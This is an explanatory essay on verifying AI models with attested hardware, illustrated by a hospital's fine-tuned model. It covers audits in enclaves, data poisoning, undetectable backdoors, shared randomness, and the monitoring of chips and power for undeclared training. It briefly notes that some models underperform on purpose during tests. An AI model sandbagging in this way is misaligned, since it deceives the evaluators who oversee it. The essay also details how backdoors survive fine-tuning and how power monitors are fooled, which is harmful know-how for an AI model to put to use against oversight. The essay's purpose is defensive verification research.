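1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit machine, the developer sends it in encrypted form to a TEE, which quantizes it. The TEE publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the full and quantized versions.
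2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the quote of a fresh TEE. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall score. An attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model for clients and stops if its hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

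With this evidence, the hospital could confirm that the same model earned the score and wrote a particular letter. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to pass.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which runs on ordinary processors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. These are the results for two of them, MMLU and ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that includes attempts to provoke harmful answers:

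| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper's summary puts the cost of enclave inference at 2.2 times that of unprotected processor inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. But by the prices in the table, 21.7 is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At the enclave's speed, an audit of a million tokens would take more than six days.

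Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce it to about five times, but noted that a confidential machine could not yet use several GPUs together. Systems like those Asad and Grunseid tested can now use up to eight protected GPUs together, so an auditor could test a much larger model without quantizing it first.

With 500 prompts, a toxicity rate of 2.4 percent is only 12 answers, so chance alone could explain the differences in the toxicity column. The gap in accuracy between the enclave and the GPU is larger, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to lower precision and a different context size. If the developer serves the full model but audits the quantized one, the attestation shows that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

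A good score also leaves unproved whatever the questions don't cover. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a method for inserting false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1 percent of its weights. In a test on 1,025 facts, the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A general medical benchmark could easily miss a change like this, just as it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the questions. Some models also underperform on purpose during tests, which could make a model with dangerous abilities look harmless.

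Somebody also has to decide whether the test measures the right thing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even after a score is verified to be below some limit, someone must separately analyze whether the limit addresses the original concern. The most useful test for the hospital would be a private one that its own doctors write, with many rare and difficult cases. The hospital would have to repeat the test after every update, because new weights have a new hash and the old score doesn't apply to them.

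### Whether the data is sound

The hash of a dataset shows which records the provider used, but not whether they are accurate, whether the hospital had the right to use them, or whether someone poisoned them. If an old records system had swapped two dosage columns, the provider would train on the errors and the hashes would still match. They would also match if a hospital employee had added poisoned records before the hospital computed its hash.

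An attacker may not need many records to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly the same as the datasets grew, and smaller experiments found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Adding clean data therefore makes the poisoned documents harder to find without weakening the attack.

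For example, if 100 of the hospital's 100,000 records are poisoned and a doctor reads 1,000 at random, the chance of missing all of them is about

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Even if the sample includes a poisoned record, the doctor may not recognise it, because a well-made one can look like any other discharge letter.

The hospital can ask for evidence of what the dataset contains as well as which dataset was used. PAL*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, can attest dataset statistics. For instance, a program in the TEE could calculate the share of records from each age group and put it in the same report as the dataset's hash. A regulator could check the figure without reading any records, but someone outside the system still has to decide what figure is acceptable.

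Statistics can reveal a missing patient group or a column of impossible doses, but not one plausible record with a false diagnosis. They are also limited as evidence of lawful use, because a program can count the records with a consent label but can't verify that the patients consented. The hospital has to rely on the people who collected the data for that, and a signature only shows who vouched for the data.

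### Where the base model came from

The hospital's evidence starts with the hash of a base model. It shows that the provider began with the weights the developer named, but usually not how the developer trained them. Even the developer may not know about every flaw in them. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that clinical researchers often start from shared models trained largely on data from public sources, where an attacker can plant material.

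Fine-tuning on clean records may not remove a flaw in the base model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs a type of backdoor for classifiers that survives further training by gradient descent. A hospital that fine-tunes on perfect records could therefore still end up with a backdoor that somebody planted in the base model years earlier.

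In principle, the developer could extend the evidence back to pre-training, which starts with no earlier model to explain. PAL*M defines a report for this, but only for models that fit on one GPU, and the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for larger runs has not been built. Even with complete evidence, the question of data quality would come up again, for far more text than anyone could read.

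Until such evidence exists, the hospital has to rely on tests and on the developer's reputation. The base model's hash still helps because it lets clients share what they learn about that model. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a base model, every client with a fine-tuning report can immediately check whether its model descends from that base model.

### Who chose the random numbers

Fine-tuning uses random numbers, for example to set LoRA's starting values and shuffle the records. A provider that chooses these numbers can follow every other rule in the contract and still influence the result. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple models, a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the randomness while following the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with full access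 to the weights and the training data.

Their proof doesn't cover language models, but it shows why a verifier should care about seeds. They suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers can generate them together, provided that not all the servers are dishonest. The hospital and the provider could use a simple version of the joint method:

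1. The provider picks a long random number a and sends the hospital its hash.
2. The hospital picks its own random number b and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider reveals a, and the hospital checks it against the hash.
4. Both sides compute the seed as H(a ‖ b).

The provider has to commit to a before it sees b, and the hospital has to choose b before it sees a, so neither can control the seed. The provider could still abandon the job and ask to start again if it dislikes the result. The hospital should treat that as a failed check.

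Protected hardware can also generate the random numbers. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design for differentially private training, which adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. A trainer that controlled the noise could add almost none. The design therefore has a TEE on an ordinary processor generate the noise and update the model. An unprotected GPU does the heavy gradient calculations, and the TEE checks them by recomputing random samples. A hospital worried about its patients' privacy would have more reason to want this than one that cares only about accuracy.

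Agreed randomness is most useful when the provider supplies only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a client that also relies on the provider's expertise is much harder to protect, because the provider then makes many other choices that affect the model. The hospital is partly in this position. It can agree on the seeds for its own fine-tuning job, but the developer chose the base model's design and random numbers before the hospital became a client.

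### What lies outside the measured system

The hospital's service may include other software besides the main model. A router may choose which model gets the question. A second model may condense a long patient file before the main model reads it. The main model may use a tool to look up drug interactions, and a filter may delete a sentence from the finished letter. If the evidence covers only the main model, any of these components could change the letter while every check passes.

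Designers can extend the evidence to cover some of these gaps. The system by Duddu and He, for example, commits to each party's input before the model runs, so a client can confirm that the computation used exactly the input the client submitted. If another component had condensed the patient's file first, the committed hash would not match the hash of the hospital's copy.

Song covers more of the service, including hidden prompts, templates and the handling of tool calls, but it doesn't guarantee that a tool's reply is true. If a drug database wrongly lists two medicines as safe to combine, the proof for the resulting letter can still be valid, because the model correctly processed what the database returned. The first version also leaves out material that other models produce, such as condensed conversations or a separate safety classifier's judgements. Song suggests giving each of those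 models its own commitment.

The hospital could require the provider to list every component that can change the text, and to link the components' reports through shared hashes, as with fine-tuning and inference. A mismatch between two steps would show that something not covered by the reports had changed the text. The operator of an outside database could sign each reply. The signature would identify the source, but the hospital would still have to judge whether that source is reliable.

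### Whether anything else ran

Valid evidence of one run doesn't rule out other runs. The provider could fine-tune the hospital's model exactly as agreed, then use the same records to train a product of its own. It could also keep a copy of the finished weights and run them for someone else. Neither would change the hospital's reports.

An extra run elsewhere matters to the hospital mainly because of privacy. The hospital can reduce the risk by encrypting its records with a key that only approved software in a TEE can obtain, and by checking that this software doesn't export the records. An extra run wouldn't make its letters any worse, and it wouldn't affect the hospital's two main claims, which are about things that did happen.

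A regulator often has to establish that something did not happen. If a law requires a safety test before any large training run, a company that skips the test won't submit evidence of that run, but it can submit flawless evidence for every permitted one. A treaty inspector's task is even harder, because a government may be able to hide an entire data centre.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed accounting for the work of all the specialised chips as an answer for large-scale training. Each chip's firmware would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The owner would keep training records that explain these fingerprints, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build a secret stock.

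Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into four tasks. The last column applies them to the hospital:

| What the inspector has to verify | Possible evidence | Does the hospital need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared training and answers took place as described | Hardware reports, replays or proofs | Yes |
| The declared models and data follow the rules | Attested tests of models and data | Yes |
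| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Accounts of chip use, power sensors, network taps | Only for privacy |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre | Chip tracking, satellite images, whistleblowers | No |

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip or simplify some tasks if it only wants to confirm narrower claims, such as what a particular set of chips was used for. In a full agreement, the weakest task largely determines how strong the whole system is, because a cheat would choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Better proofs of declared runs would add little if a country could easily hide 50,000 chips.

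Even the first task is difficult to do through the largest cloud services. Ansari reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer TEE-protected inference through their model APIs, although both companies rent protected machines.

### Accounting for every chip

The third task is like checking a company's accounts. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs explain 650,000 of them, the inspector needs evidence that the chips were idle for the other 70,000, which is enough for 97 chips to work all month on something else. An operator could hide such work by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took, so the inspector also has to estimate how long they should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open technical problem.

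Power sensors could provide an independent check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the GPU ran inference or was idle. A monitor based only on these recordings detected all 188 test episodes in which short bursts of training alternated with ordinary inference. The median detection delay was three seconds, and the monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

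The result depends on a sound reference recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of data used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It gave no sign of a fault and still recognised undisguised training. An inspector would therefore have to ensure that the operator ran only permitted work during the recording.

A meter on the main power supply would be easier to install than a probe on each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of large training runs in simulated power data. Their method detected most runs over a day, even when the operator tried to hide them, and the most effective disguise made training considerably more expensive. They haven't tested the method on a real data centre, where other work with a similar rhythm could cause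 false alarms.

An inspector could also monitor the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector could later select some of the hashes and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could still train a model in secret, but would have trouble getting it out through the monitored cables. The inspector would need physical security to stop someone from carrying it out on a drive.

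None of these methods can find a data centre the inspector doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has found the data centres that house 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

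Satellites can usually find a site with the power of about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment stands out, though a government that deliberately hid a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000. A site with 100 H100s fits in an unremarkable 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory is more feasible, since very few companies can make them, but that wouldn't locate the chips already sold.

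Copies of a finished model are harder still to control. Shavit points out that people can copy weights without leaving a trace and run them on consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in AI chips might keep a model's weights encrypted, so that only other chips with the same features could use them. The encryption would have to start before anyone made an unprotected copy.

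Fine-tuning may escape a regulator altogether. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips working for several months, and Shavit's proposal doesn't cover small training jobs, including fine-tuning an existing large model. With LoRA, a job like the hospital's can run on a single GPU. Even if inspectors could one day confirm that nobody had secretly trained a new frontier model, they would struggle to confirm that nobody had fine-tuned an existing one to remove its safeguards.
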